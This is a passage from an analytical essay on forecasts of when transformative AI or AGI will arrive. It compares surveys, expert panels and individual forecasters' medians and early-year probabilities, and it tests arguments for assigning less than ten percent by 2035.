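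These respondents are less self-selected than people who publish timelines. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, about one in ten said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Only 15 percent of those invited took part in 2023. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and they expected machines to do every task about 11 years earlier than the rest, so a fully representative sample would probably give slightly earlier dates. But choosing people for their AI papers doesn't select for skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out. The answers are also now three years old.

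### How the reanalysis moved the early dates

Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts used the 2023 answers but combined the two milestones with equal weight, took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the average, and replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that pass through all three of each person's points. It gives a 20 percent probability by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. The original curve for tasks reached 20 percent probability 17 years earlier.

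The new curves had little to do with this. Some of the gamma fits were terrible. One respondent gave a 90 percent probability within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98 percent. Replacing the gamma fits still barely changed the pooled result. Most of them were acceptable, and every respondent had supplied an early point of some kind, so the curves more often filled gaps between answers than extrapolated a left tail, as Karnofsky's did.

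Pooling and wording made the difference. Among researchers who had to give a probability for the next ten years, the answers were as follows.

| Within ten years (by late 2033) | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 18% | 10% |
| Machines can do every occupation | 6% | 0% |

Averaging across both questions gives 12 percent. At least half of those asked about occupations said there was no chance at all, so the median for that question is zero and doesn't reflect the minority who disagreed. In all the cases Adamczewski plotted, the median started below the average and overtook it later, so pooling by median makes the forecast narrower at both ends. He chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one pools probabilities or dates, but he had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

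He also wanted to show how much the researchers disagreed. His pooled figure for 2048 is 20 percent, but the middle half of respondents ranged from 1 to 60 percent. For occupations in 2080 and 2100, answers clustered near zero and near certainty, and the pooled figure fell in between, where few respondents' answers were.

### Why the wording moves the date by decades

Grace and colleagues mention several possible reasons why tasks and occupations get such different answers, but nobody knows for certain. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon may well choose a later date than someone thinking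 about "tasks" in general. Some may also have read the question as asking when employers would actually replace people, despite being told not to.

The form of the question also matters. Researchers asked to name years for given probabilities put the date by which AI has a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task at 2040, 17 years away. Those asked to give probabilities for given years put it at 2057, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight them equally. One plausible cause of the gap is that the first form asks when the chance will reach 90 percent, which encourages people to assume that it will. Doubters can answer "never", and some did, but giving a low probability for a preset year is easier.

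Part of the gap in dates comes from the shape of the curves, because a fairly modest difference in probability can move a date by decades when the curve rises slowly. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the pooled curve for occupations takes about 59 years to climb from 20 to 50 percent. If a question's wording lowers everyone's probability by ten points, the date on that stretch moves back by about 20 years. The curve for tasks makes the same climb in 16 years, so the same ten points move the date by only about five.

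Small probabilities may be the least stable. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events. The effect is probably smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers. Still, a researcher who enters 0 percent for the next ten years may mean only that she doesn't expect the event by then, and a pooling method that uses her zero as entered treats the event as impossible.

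## What forecasters with late medians have said about 2035

A survey's pooled distribution can be wide even if every respondent is sure of a date, so it reveals little about any one person's uncertainty. Several forecasters with late medians have published more than one point on their own distributions, which is enough to estimate how much probability each gives to the years up to 2035. Waiting times are measured from the date of each forecast. Where a forecaster gave no figure for 2035, the estimate comes from a log-normal curve through the nearest points they gave.

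### Ege Erdil, 2023 to 2025

*AI Timelines*, which Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong published, is a three-hour written debate from November 2023 between Erdil, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo. Ord later suggested mixing their three forecasts for remote jobs. The median was 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 (the early 2060s) for Erdil.

When pressed to justify such a late date, Erdil gave a one in three chance that the wait would be more than 75 years and a one in five chance that it would be more than 175. He said the median mostly expressed the odds at which he would bet. With a 40-year median, those two probabilities imply spreads of 1.46 and 1.75.

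When a curve is fitted only to someone's late dates, the probability it gives for early years can be an artefact of the curve, as it was for Karnofsky. But Erdil also gave an early figure, a 6 percent chance of AGI by 2027, compared with 20 percent from Cotra and 50 percent from Kokotajlo. A log-normal with a 40-year median and a spread of 1.46 gives 5.9 percent by the end of 2027, so it fits his early estimate well. The two spreads give a 21 and 25 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2035.

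His stated reasoning leads to a similar number. He thought there was a 50 percent chance that a compute-based model such as Tom Davidson's captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he said, his forecast would have looked much like Cotra's. Cotra's median was late 2036, so she gave slightly less than 50 percent by the end of 2035, and half of that is about 24 percent. The same calculation gives at least 10 percent by 2027, where he said 6, so his answers aren't fully consistent. Still, both numbers for 2035 are above 20 percent, even though his median was in the 2060s.

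By early 2025 Erdil had cut his median to 30 years. He and Barnett discussed what had changed in *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a podcast from March. Erdil had expected AI to take about twice as long to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as it seemed to be taking. He had also expected the leading companies to need ten years to reach annual revenues of $30 billion or $100 billion, but they now looked likely to do so by 2028 or 2029. He considered the revenue more informative.

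When he posted the 30-year figure under the original debate, a reader asked for his 10th percentile instead of his median, but nobody answered in the thread.

In April Erdil told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI to do literally all remote work around 2045, though Patel titled that part of the interview "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's article later that month also put the median about 20 years away and gave a 30 percent chance within ten years, which makes his hazard rate nearly constant. A log-normal distribution fitted to both figures has a spread of 1.32 and an 80% interval from 2029 to 2134. It puts the probability by the end of 2035 at 32 percent.

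Between March and April, Erdil's median for much the same milestone moved by ten years, which is less than a third of a standard deviation because his distribution is so wide. Between 2023 and 2025, his median moved from the early 2060s to about 2045, but the probability he gave for 2035 or earlier rose by only 7 to 11 percentage points.

Many people with short timelines expect AI to speed up its own software development while the stock of computing power hardly grows. Erdil argued against this scenario in the April article, but he still put about a 10 percent chance on algorithmic progress becoming ten times faster for at least a few months within the next decade, with the compute stock no more than doubling. People often treat a probability of about 10 percent as the threshold for taking an early date seriously.

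His forecast for economic growth was later. In the March podcast, he gave a median of about 35 years, or 2060, for growth to exceed 5 percent a year for a couple of years in a row. He gave no probability for any earlier date. If that forecast had the same spread as his April forecast for remote work, it would imply a 19 percent chance by the end of 2035, but the spread might have been narrower or wider.

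Erdil doesn't seem to have published a new distribution in 2026. FutureSearch's chart, updated that April, lists him last of its fifteen forecasters, just after Tamay Besiroglu.

### Besiroglu and Barnett

Besiroglu and Erdil worked together at Epoch AI and then co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu said he was a little more bullish than Erdil and that listeners should take five years or 20 percent off Erdil's predictions. That makes his median 2040 or 2041.

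He said nothing about an early tail. If he meant that every wait in Erdil's distribution should be 20 percent shorter, his probability by the end of 2035 would be 38 percent. But he may have meant only the median, and the remark was too casual to support much calculation.

Besiroglu added that his answer depended on whether AI had to do literally everything that people can do remotely, or only most of it. Erdil had chosen the stricter definition. A forecaster who thinks a few remote jobs will be very hard to automate can give a late date for automating all remote work and a much earlier one for nearly all of it. Quoting only the late date makes AI's effect on most remote workers seem further away than the forecaster believes it is.

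Matthew Barnett, who discussed timelines with Erdil in the March podcast, was close to the most bullish person at Epoch AI, but his median for growth above 30 percent was still 20 years away or slightly more. He expected growth above 5 percent sooner, in 10 to 15 years. He explained that he was only 70 to 80 percent sure growth would reach 30 percent even if AI could do everything as well as people at a reasonable cost.

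His answers contain enough information for a rough estimate of the spread. He put the capabilities needed for such growth 10 to 15 years away, or perhaps less. Suppose his median for them was 12.5 years, and that if they led to explosive growth at all, they did so at once. With a 75 percent chance that they would, his probability of explosive growth reaches 50 percent when his probability of the capabilities reaches 50/75, or 67 percent. If that takes 20 years, the spread for the capabilities is

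σ = ln(20/12.5) / 0.431 = 1.09,

by the same method as for Karnofsky's late dates. Barnett would then give the capabilities about 45 percent by the end of 2035, and explosive growth three quarters of that, or about a third. Any delay between the capabilities and the growth would lower the figure. This is a long way from a stated forecast, but it shows how a late median can come from doubt about whether an event will happen at all. Such doubt makes the median later without necessarily making an early date unlikely.

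### Lifland and Ord

In 2022, Eli Lifland gave advanced AI a median arrival date of about 2050 and about a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2036. These figures imply a spread of about 0.8 and a probability of roughly 18 percent by the end of 2035. He was much more certain of the date than Erdil, with an 80 percent interval from about 2032 to 2100, but his spread was still well above the level where the left tail becomes narrow.

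In 2022 he gave about a one in six chance of advanced AI by January 2035. By the start of 2026, that date had become his median for AI at the level of top experts. The milestones aren't identical, but someone with his 2022 distribution should have expected to make a change of roughly this size now and then. His dates moved earlier again in the spring. The AI Futures Project reported that his median for an Automated Coder had shifted by about as much as Kokotajlo's.

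A reader of Forethought's essay pointed out that Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from 2028 to 2165. Kokotajlo has an earlier median than Lifland, but his interval ends later, running from 2027 to 2195.

Toby Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI isn't late compared with Erdil's, but he has argued at length against treating short timelines as settled. A log-normal curve through his median and his 10 percent date, three years away, gives a 43 percent chance by the end of 2035. His estimate of about a 1 in 5 chance within five years leads to almost the same figure.

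In Forethought's essay, Ord writes that more conservative people say AI is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than just a few, and that his own distribution agrees. If we use the wider spread he gives to dates after his median, he puts about 19 percent on a wait of 10 to 20 years and 10 percent on a wait of three years or less. He can therefore agree with the conservative remark and still give AI a only slightly less than even chance of arriving by 2035.

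One reader objected that Ord's milestone was too vague, because AI might become able to take over the world well before or after it made half of all people unemployable. Ord agreed that the markers could be reached at different times. He preferred them to a question about 99 percent of remote jobs because the answer to that depends so much on the last few jobs, some of which people might keep for reasons such as legal responsibility. He wanted to forecast the deadline for AI safety work, which could come while people still held those last few jobs.

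### The expert panel of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. It also surveys superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public. The eighth round ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave dates assuming this would happen. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

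The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median answers were a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast, but that date also assumes AGI comes this century. To account for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, we multiply each percentage by 0.8, which gives 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall median is therefore 2057 or 2058.

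The panel's probability of AGI by the end of 2035 depends on how we extend the curve to the years before 2039. A log-normal curve through the 25 and 50 percent dates has a spread of 0.88 and gives 14.2 percent by the end of 2035 if AGI comes this century. Multiplying by the 0.8 probability that it does gives about 11 percent. A log-uniform curve through the same dates gives 8 percent, and spreading the 20 percent probability by the end of 2039 evenly over the years up to then gives 14 percent. So we can't tell from the institute's published figures whether the panel's probability is above or below 10 percent.

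With the log-normal, the hazard averages 1.2 percent a year until 2035 and 2.6 percent a year from 2035 to 2050. The panel evidently expects AGI to become more likely over time, but the increase is far smaller than the fivefold rise that someone with a 2045 median would need to assume to put only 10 percent on AGI by 2035.

This distribution may not match any panel member's view, because each published number is the median of the experts' answers to a separate question. The expert with the median answer on whether AGI comes this century may be far from the median on when it comes. Medians also don't show how far the most bullish members are from everyone else, as was the case with Anna's forecast.

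The question is also about agreement among panellists, which may come after AGI itself. A company could have the system and not sell it, or panellists could spend years arguing about one difficult occupation. If an expert expects a two-year delay, her forecast for AGI existing by 2035 equals her forecast for agreement by 2037. On the log-normal curve, that raises the probability of AGI by 2035 from 11 percent to 16 percent.

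The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) drew criticism for reporting an earlier answer from the panel as a probability. The institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert thought 23 percent of panellists would choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for AI in 2030. An expert who was certain that the rapid scenario wouldn't happen could still give that answer if she expected 23 percent of her colleagues to get it wrong, so the figure can't be used as the panel's left tail. The 2026 question avoids this problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

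The same 2026 survey asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 24 percent chance to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. Together, that is a 35 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture, a fair description of transformative AI. If the hazard is constant, 35 percent by the end of 2040 implies 25 percent by the end of 2035. Even if the hazard rises as steeply as in the Weibull curve that gives a forecaster with a 2045 median 10 percent by 2035, the figure is 14 percent.

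The panel gave 35 percent to AI having an effect as large as agriculture's by 2040, but, oddly, only about 20 percent to agreement on AGI by 2039. One reason may be that the institute reported averages for the impact scale and medians for AGI, and averages give high estimates more influence. Panellists may also think that AI can transform society before it meets such a demanding definition. Either way, the panel's numbers for AGI aren't a reliable guide to its view of transformative AI.

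The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance before 2100, but their median date, assuming it happens, was 2047. The institute's post doesn't give their 25 percent date. If their distribution had the same spread as the experts', their probability by the end of 2035 would be 14 percent.

The superforecasters also expected a nearer milestone sooner than the experts did. Their median date for AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time at software tasks of eight hours or more was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. The expert and superforecaster medians both put agreed AGI about two decades after this milestone.

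### Forecasts with narrow left tails

Superforecasters gave much lower early probabilities in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Their median probability of the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists was 1 percent by 2030, 21 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100.

Those answers put the median at about 2071. A log-normal curve between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2035, and a straight line gives 6 percent. These probabilities are low mainly because the superforecasters expected AGI so late, not because they were especially confident about the date. Their figures imply a spread of 0.7 to 0.8, close to Lifland's in 2022. With a median of 2045, a spread of 0.8 would give 17.5 percent by the end of 2035.

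The 2026 panel's superforecasters gave 80 percent for the century, similar to the tournament's superforecasters, but they put much more of that probability in the first half. They gave 40 percent by 2047, while the tournament's superforecasters had given 21 percent by 2050. The two groups may have had different members, and they answered different questions, but superforecasters seem to have moved a good deal of probability from the second half of the century to the first.

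The tournament also asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The superforecasters gave this a probability of only a few percent. Growth that fast by 2035 would also count as growth by 2100, so their probability for 2035 could be no higher. This is one of the few cases in which forecasters' probability for a late date limits how much probability they can give to early dates.

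Some economists expect an even longer wait. Erdil's article cites William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change, as believing that AI might need more than 100 years to surpass almost all people at almost everything. This claim about what might happen includes no median or probability for 2035. If we take 100 years as the median, a constant hazard gives a 7 percent probability by the end of 2035. A log-normal distribution gives 4.5 percent with Erdil's spread of 1.32 and 1.3 percent with a spread of 1.

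Erdil also mentions that some people extend the trend in how much of the economy AI has automated and get timelines of centuries. He told Patel that the economist Robin Hanson likes this method. A trend line gives a date without probabilities, so its users can't draw conclusions about 2035 until they estimate how likely the trend is to break.

### The forecasts side by side

"Borrowed" in the last column means that the forecaster gave no early figure, so the calculation uses another forecast's spread.

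| Who and when | Milestone | What they stated | Implied spread σ | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, November 2023 | AI can replace 99% of remote jobs | 6% by 2027 (for AGI), median 40 years, 1/3 over 75 years, 1/5 over 175 | 1.5–1.8 | 21–25%, computed |
| Erdil, March 2025 | Growth above 5% a year | Median 35 years | None | 19%, borrowed |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 30% within 10 years, median about 20 years | 1.3 | 32%, computed |
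| Besiroglu, April 2025 | All remote work | Median 2040 or 2041 | None | 38%, borrowed |
| Barnett, March 2025 | Growth above 30% a year | Median about 20 years | 1.1 (for the capabilities) | About a third, computed with added assumptions |
| Lifland, 2022 | Advanced AI | 20% by 2036, median about 2050 | 0.8 | 18%, computed |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 10% within 3 years, 20% within 5, median 2038, 90% within 100 years | 1.1 before the median, 1.7 after | 43%, computed |
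| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% by 2100 | 0.9 before 2050, 0.7 after | 8–14%, computed |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 40% by 2047, 80% by 2100 | None | 14%, borrowed |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 | 0.7–0.8 | 4–6%, computed |
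| Nordhaus, cited in 2025 | AI surpasses almost everyone at almost everything | Might take over 100 years | None | No forecast |

None of the eleven entries includes a probability for the end of 2035. The closest are Erdil's 30 percent within ten years and Lifland's 20 percent by 2036. Five entries include no early figure at all, so a reader who knows only those medians has to guess the left tail or take it from someone else's forecast.

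Some of the older forecasts would now be slightly lower, because AI hasn't automated all remote work yet. If we remove the probability that Erdil's curves place before the end of 2026, his 2025 figure falls from 32 to 30 percent and his 2023 figure falls to between 17 and 19 percent.

Individuals with medians of 2050 or earlier who also gave an early figure put the probability by 2035 well above 10 percent. No one in the table gave a median near 2045 with a narrow left tail. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett were colleagues who had argued about these questions for years and may well have learned to think about uncertainty in the same way. People who distrust such forecasts altogether are also less likely to publish one.

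Forecasters with medians after 2055 have given very different probabilities for 2035. Erdil in 2023 and the tournament's superforecasters in 2022 had medians less than ten years apart, but he gave 2035 about four or five times as much probability as they did. He thought the compute-based models had an even chance of being right, which kept his near-term probability high even though he expected a long wait if they were wrong.

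Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders published the best-known estimate far below 10 percent. In 2023, they gave transformative AGI less than a 1 percent chance by 2043. Anyone who accepts their figure can hardly keep a median of 2045, because that would require putting at least 49 percent on the two or three years in between.

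## Arguments for less than ten percent by 2035

Many arguments for expecting AI to arrive late apply equally to every year, so they are reasons to move a median from 2045 to 2060 or 2100. A forecaster who uses them to lower her probability for 2035 but leaves her median at 2045 has applied them only to the early years. To keep that median and give less than 10 percent by 2035, she needs an argument that lowers the probability of AI arriving in the next nine years much more than in the ten after them.

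### Ten steps that must all succeed

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the most detailed case for a very low probability in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest's organisers defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and to require that the systems already be working at scale for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

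| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
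| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

None of these numbers looks extreme. Ten steps at 58 percent each would give the same 0.4 percent. For the combined probability to reach 10 percent, the typical step needs a probability of 79 percent, and to reach 50 percent it needs 93 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to put in their own figures, and predict that readers who do so will find it hard to get above 10 percent.

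They also admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to produce low odds. Their framework could mislead by overlooking other routes to AGI, or by using probabilities that don't really assume the earlier steps have succeeded. They think they have avoided both mistakes.

The second mistake is to multiply the steps' unconditional probabilities when their outcomes are correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance of success, and an even chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 26 percent chance. Someone who doesn't know which is true gives every step 58 percent, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.4 percent. The correct answer is 17 percent, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Each success is evidence that AI is easy, so the conditional probabilities start at 58 percent and climb to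 76, 85 and then nearly 90.

The figures in the table don't climb like that until the second half. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did make some allowance by assuming that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does. They also argued that success makes some later steps harder, because governments would regulate a technology that threatened everyone's job, and a country that was losing the race might start a war. That seems right, but it is harder to accept 16 percent for cheap operation in a world that has already invented AGI algorithms and a way for AI to learn faster than people, since such AI could presumably help make itself cheaper.

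A good result in one step can also make up for a poor result in another. If software and hardware must together improve 10,000-fold, and each has an even chance of improving at least 100-fold, the chance that they reach the combined target is 50 percent, provided the two estimates are independent and symmetrical in ratios. Requiring a 100-fold improvement from each would give only 25 percent, because it ignores cases where good software compensates for disappointing hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined software and hardware properly in their third step, so this objection doesn't apply there. It does apply to robots, because a smarter AI can get more work out of a clumsy machine. The steps about wars and depressions also depend on timing. A war counts only if it delays AGI beyond 2043, and a war in 2038 can't delay AGI that arrived in 2032.

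The third step lowers the probability most, and it depends on how much computation the human brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put that at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, and they were 80 percent sure that AGI would need an amount within four orders of magnitude of that. Erdil uses 10¹⁵ for the brain, which is below their range. Which estimate is used determines whether cheap AGI is far away or the hardware for it already exists. An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and about half that at the 16-bit precision Erdil uses. One H100 therefore roughly matches one brain on his estimate. Epoch AI puts its price at about $25,000, which over five years of continuous use comes to 57 cents an hour before electricity and buildings. On Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, matching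 one brain would take 100,000 to a million H100s.

AI companies' revenue suggests that the higher figure is a poor guide to how much computation AI's current work needs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of a little over a million H100s at the end of 2025, when its revenue was running at $9 billion a year. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, that much hardware had the computing power of one to ten people. However, the jobs that AI can't yet do may need far more computation than the work it does today.

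Even if cheap operation were certain, the product would be only 2.5 percent, and if the first three steps were all certain, it would be 10.4 percent. The result is low as much because of the number of steps as because of any one of them.

A forecaster with a 2045 median can't use the 0.4 percent estimate, but she could borrow its structure. Suppose ten projects run side by side, each with its own constant yearly chance of success, and AI arrives when the slowest one finishes. With a median of 2045, the probability by 2035 is only 4 percent, because all ten projects would have to finish early. With five projects it is 9 percent, and with two it is 19 percent. So a long list of necessary steps can narrow the left tail if the steps are independent. If most of them depend on the same thing, such as how much compute AI needs or how good AI becomes at research, they will tend to finish together,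 and the list will narrow the tail less.

### Breakthroughs still to come

Today's methods may be unable to produce the AI in question at any scale, so that someone must first discover something new. This is a common reason for a late median, but it doesn't make early arrival unlikely. If a single breakthrough is needed and is equally likely to come in any year, given that it hasn't come already (a constant hazard), a 2045 median implies a 28 percent chance by 2035.

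The figure falls if several breakthroughs have to come one after another. Suppose AI needs n of them, nobody can begin on one before the last is finished, and each then comes at an average rate of r a year. AI has arrived within t years if at least n breakthroughs have happened by then, so

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(n−1)/(n−1)!].

Fixing the median at 19 years determines r.

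| Breakthroughs needed | Average wait for each | Probability by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 years | 28% |
| 2 | 11 years | 19% |
| 3 | 7 years | 13.5% |
| 4 | 5 years | 9.9% |
| 5 | 4 years | 7.4% |
| 10 | 2 years | 1.9% |

To get below 10 percent by 2035, a forecaster has to assume that at least four successive breakthroughs remain, and she has to be fairly optimistic about each of them. If four breakthroughs each took 11 years on average, her median would be about 2068.

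She must also know how many breakthroughs are missing. If she thinks every number from two to six is equally likely, her average is still four, but with a 2045 median her probability by 2035 is 18 percent, mostly because only two or three might be missing. If she starts with four and one turns out to be unnecessary, her probability by 2035 rises to 25 percent, while her median moves only to late 2040.

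The four might include abilities that Wiblin says current models may lack and current training may be bad at instilling, such as coping with situations far from anything in the training data, learning from few examples, and having original insights. Others add learning on the job. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* reports that when Epoch had frontier models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* 30 times, they did not improve with practice and scored far below expert humans.

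AI models are also weak at long, messy projects. In a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. In July, Wiblin reported that models were finishing with around $10,000, ten times as much as a year earlier, but the benchmark's makers think a good human player could make over $60,000. The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no means of cooking, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The newest models still fall short on ordinary office work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the six models that Epoch tried on its own tasks in November met its standard for employees.

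These gaps are real, but they don't show that AI needs four successive breakthroughs. Some may be the same gap seen from different sides. A model that could learn from experience would presumably improve at the board game and also stop ordering eggs. Researchers can also work on several gaps at once, which raises the probability by 2035 slightly, from 9.9 to 11 percent if four independent breakthroughs can come in any order. And some gaps may close without any breakthrough. In October 2025, many people in the industry thought AI agents would stay useless until continual learning was solved or models changed in some other major way. Two months later, programmers were leaving agents to do whole projects, and Wiblin could find no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. More data and compute had made the models less likely to fail at each step.

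Original insight now looks like a weaker candidate for what will hold AI back, at least in mathematics. In May an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August, and that 6 percent credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

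Progress on messy work is harder to judge. Wiblin says models have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure", and that nobody has a test that would show whether the gap between their performance on messy and tidy tasks is narrowing or widening. If it is widening, something may well be missing, which would be evidence that one breakthrough is needed, possibly two. Nobody seems to have made a good case for a specific number as high as four.

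### Enough computing power for the whole workforce

Erdil's case for a late date depends on how much computing capacity companies have to build. He expects AI to need at first at least as much computation as the people it replaces. Computers' speed advantage over people shrinks as tasks get closer to what brains evolved to do. They are billions of times faster at arithmetic, but by his estimate only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of research an AI agent does.

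If each human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, all the brains in the world perform about 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips provided a total of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Erdil calculated that in 20 years, if chips kept getting cheaper at the usual rate, spending $10 trillion a year on them would provide 10²⁶. He took this as a sensible default for when AI's work overtakes human work in economic importance.

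The gap is a factor of 25,000, or 14.6 doublings. Epoch AI now estimates that the capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If total capacity grows at the same pace, 14.6 doublings will take 11 years and finish at the end of 2035, a decade before Erdil's median.

More recent figures give nearly the same answer. Epoch AI estimates that all chipmakers together had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. If sales keep growing at the current rate, the total will reach roughly 53 million by the end of 2026, or 5 × 10²² FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. That would leave a factor of 2,000 still to make up.

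| Growth in the world's AI compute from the end of 2026 | Date it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year (all chips since 2022) | mid-2033 |
| 2.5-fold a year (recent chip sales) | spring 2035 |
| 2.3-fold a year (Nvidia chips since 2019) | early 2036 |
| 2.5-fold through 2030, then 1.5-fold | late 2040 |
| 2.5-fold through 2028, then 1.5-fold | early 2043 |
| 2.5-fold through 2030, then 1.3-fold | end of 2045 |

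The historical rates in the first and third rows come from Epoch AI's data on all chips and its separate series for Nvidia. The lower rows are more plausible, because spending can't keep rising this fast unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. Investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Even if chips improve by 49 percent a year, sustaining 2.5-fold annual growth until 2035 would require investment of more than $70 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June projection that, in the third quarter of 2026, investment by five of the largest technology companies would begin to exceed the cash their businesses bring in.

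So the physical argument supports a median around 2045 well, but a forecaster who wants a narrow left tail must also be sure of the threshold. On the path in the last row, the world has about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second at the end of 2035, one fourteenth of Erdil's threshold of 10²⁶. If her uncertainty about the threshold is symmetrical on a log scale, she can give 10 percent by 2035 only if she is 80 percent sure that the true requirement is within a factor of 14 of 10²⁶. If she is 80 percent sure only of a factor of 100, her probability is about 22 percent, after she excludes the requirements that the world has already passed.

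A factor of 14 is small compared with the gap between the two brain estimates, Erdil's and the one from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, which differ by a factor of at least 100,000. Erdil's threshold is also ten times the combined computing power of all living people's brains, including those of children, farmers and the retired, although the milestone covers only jobs that people can do from a computer. Erdil says it is unclear whether AI will use computation more or less efficiently than brains overall.

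FLOP per second may not be the right unit, because running agents depends heavily on a chip's memory and on how fast chips can communicate. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Five more years at the faster rate would multiply capacity by 2,000, enough to close the remaining gap by the end of 2031. A single year's figure can't support a projection that long, but it is another reason to doubt that the threshold is accurate to within a factor of 14.

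### Slower revenue and slower research

Erdil reached a similar date by extrapolating revenue. He estimated that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asked when AI revenue would reach that amount. From early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion a quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries, which he thought too pessimistic. He preferred to assume that the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles.

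AI revenue has since grown very fast. In July, Wiblin estimated that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown over six months at an annualised 700 percent, doubling every four months, and said they were on track for more than $200 billion a year between them by the end of 2026. Reaching Erdil's threshold of $20 trillion from there would take 6.6 more doublings. If the next doubling takes four months and growth then slows as Erdil expected, revenue reaches the threshold in the second half of 2034. With the same slowdown, it gets there in mid-2038 if the next doubling takes six months, and at the end of 2049 if it takes a year.

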